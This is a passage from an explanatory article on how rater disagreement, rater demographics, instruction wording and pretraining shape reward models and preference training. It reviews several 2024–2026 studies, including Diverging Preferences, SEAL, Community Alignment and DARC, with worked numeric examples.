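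The arithmetic applies to any error that raters share, including a misreading of the instructions. If a contractor trains 200 people with the same worked examples, all of which reward long answers, they may all conclude that "helpful" means complete. The developer's usual check might not reveal this. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that if a reward model's test ratings come from the same pool as its training ratings, they contain the same bias, so the model's predictions look accurate.

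Some differences between groups may also come from the raters' state rather than from how they interpret the instructions. If a company sends its most disturbing work to one country, raters there may choose comforting replies more often because of that work, however they interpret "helpful".

### Split pairs in real data

In real datasets, raters disagree about many pairs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual judgements behind two datasets previously released with only combined results. In MultiPref, four raters compared the replies in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each reply in about 12,000 pairs for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Raters disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out cases where they had at most a slight preference.

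The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%:

| Class | What raters seemed to disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | What an unclear request was asking for | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
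| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Whether a request was safe to answer | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Whether the model was able to answer | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Which of two refusals was better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes, invented facts or garbled text | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause in both datasets. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, raters split between a 356-word reply and a 53-word one. This choice resembles the one between the full list and the single first step.

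Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from raters' individual preferences rather than errors. Their categories make it unlikely that carelessness alone explains most splits, but they can't show what raters were thinking. The researchers inferred the causes from the replies, without asking the raters, and agreed only moderately with one another (a kappa of about 0.6). A split over length could therefore still come from a difference of meaning, a difference of values or a non-attitude. For the fourth premise, it matters that many splits follow visible features such as length and format, which a reward model can learn to score.

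The researchers then trained reward models on each dataset and tested them on 500 new pairs. The models scored the two replies about as far apart when raters had split as when they agreed. In one HelpSteer2 model, the average gap was 1.57 points when raters agreed and 1.34 when they strongly disagreed. Skywork, a leading public reward model, gave the reply it scored higher an average 76% chance of winning even in pairs that most raters called a tie, compared with 84% when they agreed on a winner. When Zhang and colleagues used small gaps to detect pairs on which raters had split, the standard models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

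This is worse than the two-reply calculation predicts, since a 60/40 split should produce a small gap. The calculation assumes that many raters judge the same pair, but a real reward model learns from a handful of judgements per pair and has to score new pairs by their features. If it has learned that longer replies usually win, it may score a long reply much higher even in a pair where people disagree about whether the longer reply is better.

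Majority voting, which keeps only the majority's choice for each pair, removes even more information. Zhang and colleagues describe it as standard practice. Suppose panels of five raters from the 60/40 pool judge many pairs like A and B. The majority picks the full list in 64% of them, so the fitted gap grows from 0.31 to 0.58. With panels of 101, the majority picks it 94% of the time and the gap reaches 2.7, more than the 2 points that any individual rater felt. Training on every judgement avoids exaggerating the gap, but the models that Zhang and colleagues trained that way were no better at detecting when raters were split.

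Language models that judge replies in place of people have a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues used a common prompt for such judges and got a clear winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs on which raters disagreed and 73.1% of those on which they agreed.

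## What trained models show of their raters

Researchers can test whether raters' leanings affect a model by training copies of it on ratings from different groups and keeping everything else the same. Any systematic difference between the copies then has to come from the ratings. Auditing a finished reward model takes less work, but its biases may have other sources, especially the pretraining text.

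### One model and several groups of raters

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person read five replies, from a pool of 1,761, to prompts about gender and rated how far they agreed that each reply was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive, stereotypically biased and helpful. This gave 27,375 ratings in all. The replies came from a model with no safety filtering. The researchers told it to answer sometimes as an empathetic person and sometimes as someone who believes in patriarchy, so the replies varied a lot.

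All participants saw the same definitions, in English or German. Toxicity meant rudeness, disrespect, threats or attacks on particular groups, and emotional awareness meant correctly identifying and considering the user's emotions.

The groups rated somewhat differently, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's own rating level. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. For emotional awareness, conservatives' odds of giving a higher rating were 27% higher than liberals', and Black raters' odds were 44% higher than White raters'. These figures compare odds, so the differences in the share of raters are smaller. If half of women agreed that a reply was toxic, about 45% of men would. If half of White raters called a reply emotionally aware, about 59% of Black raters would. Country made no significant difference to ratings of any of the five qualities.

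The researchers then trained seven open models, with between one and 14 billion parameters, on each group's ratings in turn. The two groups in each comparison supplied equal numbers of ratings. There was no separate reward model. The researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy straight from pairs of better and worse replies. It keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces the reward with the change in the policy's own probabilities:

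score of a reply = log(its probability now) − log(its probability before training)

If training doubles the probability of reply A and halves that of reply B, their scores are 0.69 and −0.69, and the formula predicts that raters prefer A 80% of the time. The study therefore tests whether raters' leanings show up in the finished assistant, but it doesn't produce a reward model to examine.

Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the trained models' replies. It rated toxicity from 0 to 1 and marked each reply as emotionally aware (1) or not (0). The table gives the average differences across the seven models:

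| Ratings used in training | Quality scored | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.010 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.001 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 |

A difference of 0.049 means about five more replies in every hundred counted as emotionally aware. Nobody would notice that in a single conversation, though it could add up over millions. The difference is also fairly large for this kind of training, since training on all raters' emotional awareness ratings raised the score by only 0.083 over the untrained model.

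The gender difference is small by the same comparison. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings cut toxicity by 0.242, about seven times as much as the difference between women's and men's ratings. How the researchers handled disagreement among raters also mattered more than gender. When they kept only the majority's rating of each reply, the reduction shrank to 0.158.

### How far the result can be trusted

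Models trained on ratings from the groups that rated replies more favourably scored worse. Men saw less toxicity, for example, and the models trained on their ratings were scored as more toxic. But GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, and if its scores for emotional awareness are closer to those White liberals would give, the models trained on White liberals' ratings would score higher even if every group were equally happy with the model trained on its own ratings. Two experts checked 50 replies and agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85% of the time, but this doesn't show whether Black or conservative raters would agree with it. The results therefore show that the models differed, but not which group's model was better.

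Ali and colleagues also describe the effects as consistent across the seven models, which makes it unlikely that the effects depend on one model's quirks. This consistency is weaker evidence about the groups, because all seven models learned from the same people. Only 138 participants were Black, and each rated five replies, so they can't have contributed more than 690 ratings of emotional awareness to the training data. If those 138 people happened to be unusual, all seven models would reflect that. Training separate models on two random halves of the same raters would show how much difference chance alone makes, but none of the study's four experiments did this.

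The differences didn't extend to the quality that wasn't rated. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings didn't differ significantly in emotional awareness from those trained on men's (p = 0.86). Models trained on emotional awareness ratings didn't differ significantly in toxicity either, whether the raters were liberal or conservative (p = 0.50) or White or Black (p = 0.88).

The result for the toxicity ratings is not very informative. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.068, so a gender difference one-seventh that size would be about 0.01, too small to detect. The result for the emotional awareness ratings is more informative. Training on everyone's emotional awareness ratings also cut toxicity, by about 0.15. If the liberal and conservative models had differed in toxicity by the same proportion as they did in emotional awareness, the gap would have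 been roughly 0.09, well above the gender difference that the study detected. The models seem to have learned how each group judged emotional awareness, not a broader liberal or conservative outlook.

The study doesn't show whether the groups understood the words differently. The shared definitions should have reduced differences in interpretation, but people can still disagree about what "disrespect" means. The researchers didn't ask participants what they counted as disrespectful. Members of the same group also disagreed about toxicity (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.33 and 0.44), so no group applied a single standard.

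### Fairness judgements in an earlier experiment

In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) had already trained models on the judgements of different groups of raters, though these were classifiers that predict people's answers, not assistants. They showed 1,000 people pairs of similar, often toxic comments that mentioned different groups, such as Catholics in one and women in the other. Each person judged 20 pairs and said whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment but not the other. The researchers chose pairs on which earlier raters had disagreed.

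Answers varied with age, education and politics, but not with gender. Some of these differences changed when people were asked how they thought the average American would answer. People over and under 38 differed significantly both in their own answers and in their predictions for the average American, but in opposite directions. As with the harm ratings of images, the difference between groups depended on whose standpoint people took.

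Classifiers trained on different groups' answers made different predictions. But a classifier trained on one group usually predicted that group's answers no better than the other classifiers did. Some groups' answers, such as those of people aged 38 and over, were easier to predict regardless of which group a classifier was trained on.

This casts some doubt on the fourth premise. If a group has its own standard of fairness and a model learns it, that model should have an advantage in predicting that group's answers. Kern and colleagues found no such advantage for screen layouts either. Perhaps older people answered more consistently. A classifier trained on younger people's answers might then predict 75% of older people's answers and only 68% of younger people's, without having learned a standard particular to either group. Changing the raters changed the classifiers, but that doesn't show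 that the classifiers learned what the members of a group had in common.

### Whose opinions score well

Most developers and users can't retrain a model on selected raters, but anyone can test an open reward model by giving it text to score. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) had seven such models score each possible answer to questions from American opinion surveys as a reply. It then turned the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 groups of survey respondents.

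Suppose that a question has three answers, and that a reward model scores them 2, 1 and 0:

| Answer | Reward score | Model's share | Group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 2 | 67% | 50% |
| Unsure | 1 | 24% | 30% |
| Disagree | 0 | 9% | 20% |

Each share in the third column is e raised to the answer's score, divided by the sum of that quantity over all three answers. The method measures the model's distance from the group by comparing their running totals. The model's total is 67% after the first answer and 91% after the second, while the group's is 50% and then 80%. The gaps are about 17 and 11 points. Dividing their sum by the largest possible value, 200 points, gives a distance of 0.14, so the match is 0.86 out of 1.

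How well the scores matched people's opinions depended mostly on the reward model. In a separate comparison with everyone in PRISM, the match ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But the order of the survey groups, from best to worst matched, was similar across the seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The scores best matched the opinions of less educated people in the American South. The order was very consistent for income groups (0.91) but much less consistent for ethnic groups (0.30).

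These results don't show that less educated Southerners rated the replies, because the survey respondents had nothing to do with training these models and people elsewhere may share their opinions. The method may also favour groups whose members disagree. If a reward model gave all three answers to a question the same score, its match with a group split 40/30/30 would be 0.95, but its match with a group split 70/20/10 would be only 0.70. If some groups are more divided than others on most questions, those groups will rank near the top for every reward model that gives the answers similar scores.

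### Recruitment and dialect

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for traces of individual raters in reward models. They trained the same small reward model 25 times on different subsets of a preference dataset. They included each pair of replies in 20 runs and left it out of the other five, always keeping or removing all of a person's choices together. They could then compare how well the model predicted a choice when it had seen the pair and when it hadn't. For example, if the average probability of the correct choice was 0.95 with the pair in training and 0.40 without it, the difference of 0.55 would measure how much the model had memorised the choice rather than inferred it from other cases.

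In PRISM, facts about raters were only modestly related to this difference. In the other dataset, Community Alignment, they were among the strongest predictors of it, almost entirely because of people with no more than secondary education. The reward models predicted these people's choices much worse when trained without data from them. Nearly all of these raters had joined in a second round of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less education. They didn't differ from other raters in their English or their choice of topics.

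Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models memorised this trait through the raters' prompts and preferences. The evidence also fits a simpler explanation, that the models carry a trace of a recruitment round rather than of identifiable individuals. Even when a model hadn't seen a particular person's choices, it had usually seen those of many others from the same round. If the people in that round shared a standard of their own, the model may have given it too little weight because most raters had a different one. Or their choices may have been less consistent, and so harder to predict from other people's choices. The researchers say that their results are associations, not causes.

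*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) audited reward models using paired texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English (the paper's term). The models matched human preferences about 4% less often on average on the African American Language texts, and frequently scored those texts lower.

Several things could produce that result. Raters may have marked down the dialect, as the conservative raters in Sap and colleagues' study did. The preference data may have included too little of the dialect for the reward model to learn which replies in it were good. Or the language model may have already learned the dialect poorly, or picked up unfavourable associations with it, from its pretraining text. The reward model could give the same scores in all of these cases, so an audit can find a leaning but can't identify its source. Recruiting other raters would help in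 the first case but might do little in the last.

### Before and after preference training

Researchers can narrow down the source more easily when they have versions of the same reward model from before and after it was trained on a particular dataset. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) used two versions of an open reward model. Both were trained on data on summaries, web answers and instructions, but only the later one was also trained on Anthropic's early data on helpfulness and harm.

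The researchers had GPT-4 label the texts for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were what the data was meant to teach. The other 17, such as eloquence and a positive tone, were things that a model might pick up by accident. The researchers then estimated how many points each feature added to a text's score when the others stayed the same:

| Feature | Before Anthropic's data | After Anthropic's data |
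|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | −0.85 | +2.09 |
| Eloquence | +1.40 | +0.81 |

Raters' choices evidently taught this model to favour harmless replies, which it had previously scored lower. The change of almost three points is large for scores that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. Both versions had the same pretraining, so the change is much harder to attribute to pretraining than a leaning in a finished model would be.

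Incidental features still affected the reward model's scores. Eloquent replies scored higher, and when the researchers had another model rewrite a sample of replies in a different tone, the reward model's agreement with the raters fell from 74% to 71%. The significant effects came from changes in how positive the replies sounded.

Even without rewriting, the later version scored the rejected reply higher in 26% of pairs. In 8% of pairs, the earlier version had matched the raters' choice but the later one did not. GPT-4 agreed with the raters on 86% of the pairs where both versions matched the raters' choice, but on only 34% of those where neither did.

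Revel and colleagues suggest that the two models share an understanding of helpfulness and harmlessness that sometimes differs from the raters'. They suspect this shared understanding may come from pretraining but couldn't test this without the pretraining data. Careless or doubtful choices by raters are another likely reason for the differences, since Anthropic's own researchers often disagreed with these raters. GPT-4 couldn't tell the two replies apart on helpfulness and harmlessness in 73% of pairs, so many of the raters' choices may have been close to arbitrary.

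### Love and freedom

The best evidence for the pretraining explanation comes from reward models that learned from the same choices but started from different language models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

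In an earlier study, Christian and colleagues examined two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom". The raters can't explain this difference, because both models learned from the same people.

The pattern also held across 27 positive questions. Llama-based models ranked words for personal achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words for relationships, such as "friends", higher. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing ever, as expected if the scores reflect what the models treat as good. On average, Gemma's ten highest-scoring words included five about relationships and none about achievement, while Llama's included fewer than four about relationships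 and more than two about achievement.

The researchers found that small versions of the underlying language models, Llama and Gemma, already differed in the same way in how likely they were to answer with each kind of word. The difference appeared in versions that had only been pretrained, so preference data can't have caused it.

The researchers looked for the words on which the two language models differ most by treating the difference between the models as a reward. Under the usual theory of RLHF, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama is, for each word, proportional to the logarithm of Llama's probability divided by Gemma's, plus a constant. If Llama answers "Freedom" 30% of the time and Gemma 10%, the logarithm of the ratio is 1.10. If Llama answers "Love" 5% of the time and Gemma 20%, it is −1.39.

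A word that is rare in both models can still have an enormous ratio, for example if one model gives it once in a million answers and the other once in a billion. The researchers therefore multiplied each value by the average of the two probabilities, which gives 0.22 for "Freedom" and −0.17 for "Love" in this example. With the real models, "Freedom" ranked first out of more than 85,000 entries and "Love" ranked second to last, ahead of only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller Llama and Gemma models, and the gap mostly grew with size.

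Finally, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on both base models with identical data and settings. They used two datasets with no overlap and varied the amount of data. The difference appeared again and was, in their words, "surprisingly durable".

This is strong evidence that pretraining affects reward models, and it seriously weakens the case for attributing a reward model's values to its raters. It doesn't show that raters have little influence. In the earlier study, the choice between Llama and Gemma accounted for about 27% of the variation in how differently reward models ranked words. Preference data, training methods and chance could all contribute to the rest.

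The questions also fit the pretraining explanation. Raters seldom compare one-word answers about the greatest thing ever, so preference data may contain little information about how to score them, and the reward model has to rely on associations it already had. Raters do compare detailed replies with sympathetic ones when people are in difficulty, so their choices probably matter more for a pair like the list and the condolences.

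### Separating raters from the base model

To measure both influences, researchers would have to vary the raters and the base model in the same experiment. For example, they could select some raters who take "helpful" to mean informative and others who take it to mean supportive. Both groups would judge the same pairs, and the researchers would train a reward model on each group's choices from each of two bases. The scores for the bereaved user's replies might come out like this:

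| Base model | Trained on raters who want information | Trained on raters who want support |
|---|---|---|
| Base 1 | A ahead by 2.2 | B ahead by 1.4 |
| Base 2 | A ahead by 1.6 | B ahead by 2.0 |

Here, changing the raters moves the gap between the replies by 3.6 points, while changing the base model moves it by 0.6, so the raters would be the main source of the leaning. If changing the raters moved the gap by 0.2 points and changing the base model moved it by 1, pretraining would be the main source.

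A reward model may reflect its raters' preferences on messages like the ones they saw but rely on pretraining elsewhere, so the researchers should test both kinds of message. They should also repeat the training with new samples of raters from each group. Otherwise, the effect of a few unusual raters could be mistaken for a difference in how the groups interpret the instructions.

Existing studies have covered parts of this design. Christian and colleagues varied the base model and the dataset, but their datasets weren't chosen to represent raters with different backgrounds or interpretations. Ali and colleagues came closer by training seven base models on each group's ratings. The group differences were consistent across those models, so pretraining probably didn't cause them. But their averages across the seven models don't measure how much the base model mattered, and they trained policies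 without a separate reward model.

### Which links appear together

Each study of trained models covers only some of the steps from an evaluative word to a reward model:

| Study | Wording varied | Raters' background compared | Raters asked what the word meant | What the researchers trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balagopalan and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Classifiers |
| Lerner and colleagues | Partly (own view or average American's) | Yes | No | Classifiers |
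| Ali and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Policies |
| Verhoeven and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Reward models |

Researchers have therefore studied how wording changes people's answers and the classifiers trained on them, and how rater background changes ratings and the policies trained on those. The before-and-after comparison by Revel and colleagues shows that preference data can change what a reward model scores highly, but it didn't distinguish between raters. Most of the evidence that people misunderstand a word without noticing comes from surveys that didn't involve training a model. None of the studies in the table measured what raters took the wording to mean, so none can show that differences in meaning, rather than values or noise, affected a model.

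Researchers could connect these steps by adding a training stage to the experiment described earlier, with its two countries and three instructions. With 56 raters for each instruction in each country, and 50 pairs per rater, every combination would have 2,800 choices, about four times as many ratings as the Black participants in Ali and colleagues' study could have given for emotional awareness. The researchers could then train reward models on each combination's choices, starting from at least two base models. If raters in the two countries differ only in what they take "helpful" to mean, defining the word should bring both their choices and their reward models' scores closer together.

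## Clearer instructions, other rater pools and other reward models

Developers can deal with disagreement among raters by defining "helpful", changing who rates the replies, or building reward models that keep track of disagreement. A clearer question helps when raters have misunderstood each other, more raters help when the ratings are noisy, and a reward model that records disagreement can keep averaging from hiding a minority's values. The choice also depends on which of Coyne's three roles the raters have. A developer who wants raters to apply company policy needs clear rules, while one who wants to know what the public thinks needs a good sample of the public.

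### Narrower questions

A developer who suspects that raters understand "helpful" differently can ask them more specific questions. For the replies about the dead father's bank account, raters might answer three yes-or-no questions: does the reply name the documents the bank will want, does it give a step the user could take today, and does it acknowledge the death? Reply A, the full list, does the first two but doesn't acknowledge the death. Reply B, with condolences and one first step, does the last two but doesn't name the documents. Raters who disagree about which reply is more helpful could easily agree on all six answers.

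Even with separate questions, someone has to decide whether the documents matter more than the condolences. Raters who judge overall helpfulness each decide this privately, whereas a developer who asks separate questions decides it once, by choosing a weight for each answer. This suits a developer who wants to impose a view, but it doesn't reveal which weights the raters would have chosen.

*KWBench* (2026), a test of how well language models handle professional work, splits judgements into single testable claims. For example, a judge using one of its rubrics checks whether all the goals in a plan are solitary, rather than whether the plan is good. Rubric writers list the mistakes they expect, and treat a rubric as too easy if a reply with those mistakes would still meet the mandatory criteria. The reasoning is that people and models judge a single testable claim more accurately than overall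 quality, which is a plausible design principle rather than a measured result.

Worked examples help most with thresholds, because a rater who has seen a reply that only just counts as patronising can compare later replies with it. In calibration, raters judge the same replies separately, then discuss where their answers differ. The evidence that such methods raise agreement is encouraging, but most of it comes from outside preference data. Agreement rose sharply when Röttger and colleagues gave raters detailed guidelines in their hate speech experiment, and rose less when Schmer-Galunder and colleagues rewrote their definitions. Neither team trained a reward model on the results, so these experiments can't show whether more agreement among raters produces a better one.

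All this takes staff time, and raters have to be paid for training as well as rating. Every revision of the rules also makes older ratings harder to combine with newer ones, and raters who train together may learn the same mistake.

Agreement can also rise because the questions leave out whatever raters disagreed about. For example, a third reply might open with "Sorry for your loss", list every document and tell the user to ring the bank today, but do so in a cold, bureaucratic tone. Every rater would answer yes to all three questions, and training a policy on those answers would not discourage that tone.

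### Preferences that are hard to write down

A developer can add a question about tone, and then another about whatever else turns out to be missing. Two papers from 2026 suggest that this process may never capture everything people respond to.

In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a language model score business proposals as particular experts would. Nine experts, three from language technology research and six from the IT industry, had scored proposals on six qualities, including technical validity and innovativeness. They later described their backgrounds, wrote down their criteria for each quality and explained their scores for some examples. The researchers edited a small model with this information and counted how often it matched the expert's score exactly.

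Adding an expert's written criteria to the background information made the model less accurate for seven of the nine experts. The losses ranged from under one percentage point to 13. Accuracy rose by two points for one expert and didn't change for the other. Adding the experts' reasons as well still left accuracy below the background-only level for seven experts.

Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that expert judgement is partly tacit, meaning that experts use knowledge they can't fully put into words. They also suggest that the experts, who wrote their criteria after scoring, may have rationalised what they had done. The editing method could also have caused the losses. Engineers developed such methods mainly to change facts in a model, and a paragraph of criteria that doesn't work well for editing a model with eight billion parameters might still be clear to a person. Most of the losses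 were under five points on small test sets, so some may amount to only a few scores.

The results for separate qualities are also hard to interpret. The edited model matched experts 36% of the time on technical validity, 34% on market size (the second-highest rate) and only 4% on innovativeness. The researchers suggest that the text of a proposal contains most of what someone needs to judge technical validity, whereas judging innovativeness requires outside knowledge and values. That doesn't explain the result for market size, which surely requires outside knowledge too. A match rate of 4% is worse than random guessing on any scale with fewer than 25 points, which suggests that the model's innovativeness scores were consistently too high or too low.

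The experts' own scores also changed over time. When they rescored some proposals after about three months, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, though the others moved by just one point. The sample could have been as small as eight scores, so this is at most a hint that written criteria can go out of date.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, had far more data, with 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgements in seven fields, from software and mathematics to fiction and jokes. They collected decisions that people had already made, such as which papers a conference accepted and which stories readers voted for. They compared how well three kinds of model predicted these decisions. One used only checks that a program can run. Another added written criteria, which a language model applied to each text. The full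 model also learned directly from the texts and the decisions, so it could pick up preferences that nobody had written down.

The researchers measured each model by its AUC, the probability that it scores a text people chose above one they didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For votes on short stories on the website Reddit, the criteria reached 0.665 and the full model 0.792, so the share of the predictable preference that written criteria captured was:

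(0.665 − 0.5) ÷ (0.792 − 0.5) ≈ 57%

Overall, written criteria captured at least 85% in software, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and academic peer review, though the figures were lower for some individual tasks. Jokes were easier to explain than the researchers had expected.

The researchers used four methods to search for criteria, and estimated from the rate of new discoveries how much the missing ones could add. For the short stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and they estimate that it would level off at 0.668, so the missing criteria would add little. The full model might also have exploited clues unrelated to quality, such as the time of day somebody posted a story. Removing such clues narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

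The most worrying result for developers is that a preference model lost more of the unwritten preference when written criteria had more influence on it. However, the decisions studied weren't ratings of an assistant's replies, and Spangher and colleagues don't claim to have proved that the gap consists of tacit knowledge. Some unwritten preferences also aren't worth keeping. For example, raters might share a dislike of a dialect. No developer would put that dislike in a rubric, and a model that learned only from the rubric would be better because it wouldn't learn the dislike.

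A cautious developer could ask raters the narrow questions and also which reply is better overall. If the narrow answers predict nearly all of the overall choices, the rubric probably loses little information about what raters prefer. If they don't, the developer can interview raters about the pairs where the narrow answers and the overall choice disagree.

### More raters for each reply

People who test AI models usually collect one to five ratings per item. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Forest vs Tree*, a study by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, asked whether that is enough. A developer who can pay for 1,000 ratings could have 20 people judge each of 50 items, or three people judge each of 333. If 60% of all possible raters would pick option A, the share who pick it in a panel of three typically differs from 60% by about 28 percentage points, compared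 with about 11 points in a panel of 20.

The researchers ran simulations based on real datasets, including ratings of toxic comments and unsafe chatbot conversations. For each item, they drew a spread of human answers, then generated answers for two imaginary models, one that followed the human spread exactly and one that followed it with some noise added. They then checked how reliably a test with a given number of items and raters would identify the better model.

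For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure of quality, and the cheapest design almost always had more than ten raters per item. The best design depended on which measure was used. Korn and Welty (2026), summarizing the work in *Building better AI benchmarks*, advise developers to add items if they only want to match the majority's verdict, and to add raters if they care about the whole range of opinion. An earlier study of the same trade-off, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), found that as many as 100 ratings per item could be worthwhile on a fixed budget.

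These results concern tests that compare finished models. A reward model must score replies that no one has rated, so it may gain more from many different replies than from precise votes on a few. The simulation also drew each answer independently, as if a new person had given it. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounts for the similarity among a rater's answers and finds that developers then need larger budgets to get significant results. It also notes that public datasets often omit identifiers that show which ratings came from the same person.

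### Asking 3,603 people what they prefer

Community Alignment, one of the datasets in which Verhoeven and colleagues looked for traces of raters, keeps those identifiers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a project led by Meta. The raters made 233,319 comparisons, with a median of 67 each, and at least ten people judged the replies to each of 2,582 prompts.

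The instructions, headed "Personal Opinion Only", told raters to ignore what the company or other people might value and to rank replies by their own "preferences, values, and interests". Raters therefore didn't have to guess the developer's standard or interpret the word "helpful". They explained their choice in 44% of comparisons, so researchers can look for different interpretations in those explanations.

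The new wording leaves a smaller gap. A rater who sees the bank-account message might pick the reply she would want if it were her own father, or the one she would like an assistant to give this user. Either choice reflects her personal preference. The gap widens again if a developer uses the data to train a "helpful" assistant, because the raters never said the reply they liked was the most helpful.

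Recruiting a balanced group was difficult even with pay of $28 to $90 an hour. In India, 69% of the raters were men. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that staff had to help them by video call. After the second round of recruitment, the researchers selected 2,215 people who roughly matched each country's mix of age, gender and ethnicity. Everyone received the instructions in English, so no country's sample includes people who speak no English.

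The project also pointed out that people can only choose between the replies they are shown, a problem that no choice of raters can solve. In one of its examples, some people who write "I'm struggling with a loss" would prefer a reply that affirms their faith. When language models wrote sets of four replies to everyday prompts in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets contained at least one reply with traditional values. Asking one model to write four replies that reflected different values raised this to 60%.

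To test the effect on training, the researchers had GPT-4o pick the more traditional reply in each set and trained a small Llama model on those choices. When the replies came from PRISM, GPT-4o judged the trained model's answers more traditional than the original model's 56% of the time. With the more varied replies, it did so 81% of the time. Because GPT-4o made both the training choices and the final judgments, the experiment shows that varied replies make a preference easier to learn, but not whether people with traditional values would like the result.

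Before collecting the dataset, Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. People within each country differed a lot in whether they preferred traditional or secular replies, but the countries looked much alike. For everyday requests, recruiting raters from more countries may therefore add less variety than one would expect.

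### A mixture of answers to different questions

Recruiting a wider pool of raters is a good way to fix an unrepresentative sample, but it doesn't make an ambiguous question clear. In the two-country example where only interpretations differed, raters chose the more complete reply 65% of the time in one country and 50% in the other when "helpful" was undefined. Once it was defined, the rate was the same in both countries, either 80% or 30% depending on the definition.

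A developer who recruits equally from both countries gets 57.5%. Any other mixture gives between 50% and 65%, so no recruitment plan can produce the 80% or the 30% that a clear question would have produced. The result is an average of answers to two questions, weighted by how common each interpretation is.

### Reward models that keep track of disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who described the problem of hidden context, propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score. Reply A might get "about 4, give or take 2" and reply B "about 4, give or take half a point". The developer can then see which replies people disagree about, but not why. Anonymous choices between A and B alone aren't enough to detect this disagreement, so the model has to find patterns across many replies, or the developer has to collect more information, such as who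 made each choice.

With that information, a developer can train a reward model that takes the rater or her group as an input and scores responses separately for each. This is a natural solution when raters differ in values, because a user who wants the full list and one who wants sympathy can each have an assistant that suits them. Group scores need less data from each person than individual scores do, but most of the variation in ratings is within groups, so group scores may fit an individual user badly.

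Personalising the reward model makes the error worse if the rater misread the question. Suppose a rater thinks the assistant should send the bereaved user reply B, but picks A because she takes "helpful" to mean complete. The pooled reward model from the earlier example scores A 0.31 points higher than B. Her personal model, which learns only from her choices, scores it 2 points higher. If the policy starts out equally likely to write either reply and the penalty β is 1, it writes A, the reply she didn't want, 58% of the time with the pooled scores and 88% of the time with hers. More ratings from her would only reinforce the error. Asking her which reply the assistant should send, without using the word "helpful", would reveal the misreading.

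A third method avoids replies that some people strongly dislike. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, apply it when the assistant answers, so it needs no retraining:

1. The policy writes several replies to the same message.
2. Each reply gets several scores, ideally from different people.
3. A formula turns each reply's scores into a cautious value, which gives extra weight to low scores.
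4. The assistant sends the reply with the highest cautious value. The developer can also subtract a further penalty from contested replies, or exclude the most contested ones.

The formula is:

V = −(1/c) × ln(average of e^(−cR))

R is a score, ln is the natural logarithm and c sets how cautious the method is. When c is close to zero, V is close to the ordinary average. As c grows, V moves towards the lowest score. Suppose ten raters score the two replies from 1 to 5:

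| Reply | Scores | Average | V with c = 0.1 | V with c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (full list) | Six 5s, four 2s | 3.80 | 3.69 | 2.84 |
| B (condolences and first step) | Five 4s, five 3s | 3.50 | 3.49 | 3.38 |

Reply A scores higher on the average and at the lower level of caution, but reply B scores higher when c is 1. The difference between the average and V measures how contested a reply is. When c is 1, this difference is 0.96 for A and 0.12 for B, so a developer who excludes replies with a difference above 0.5 would also choose B.

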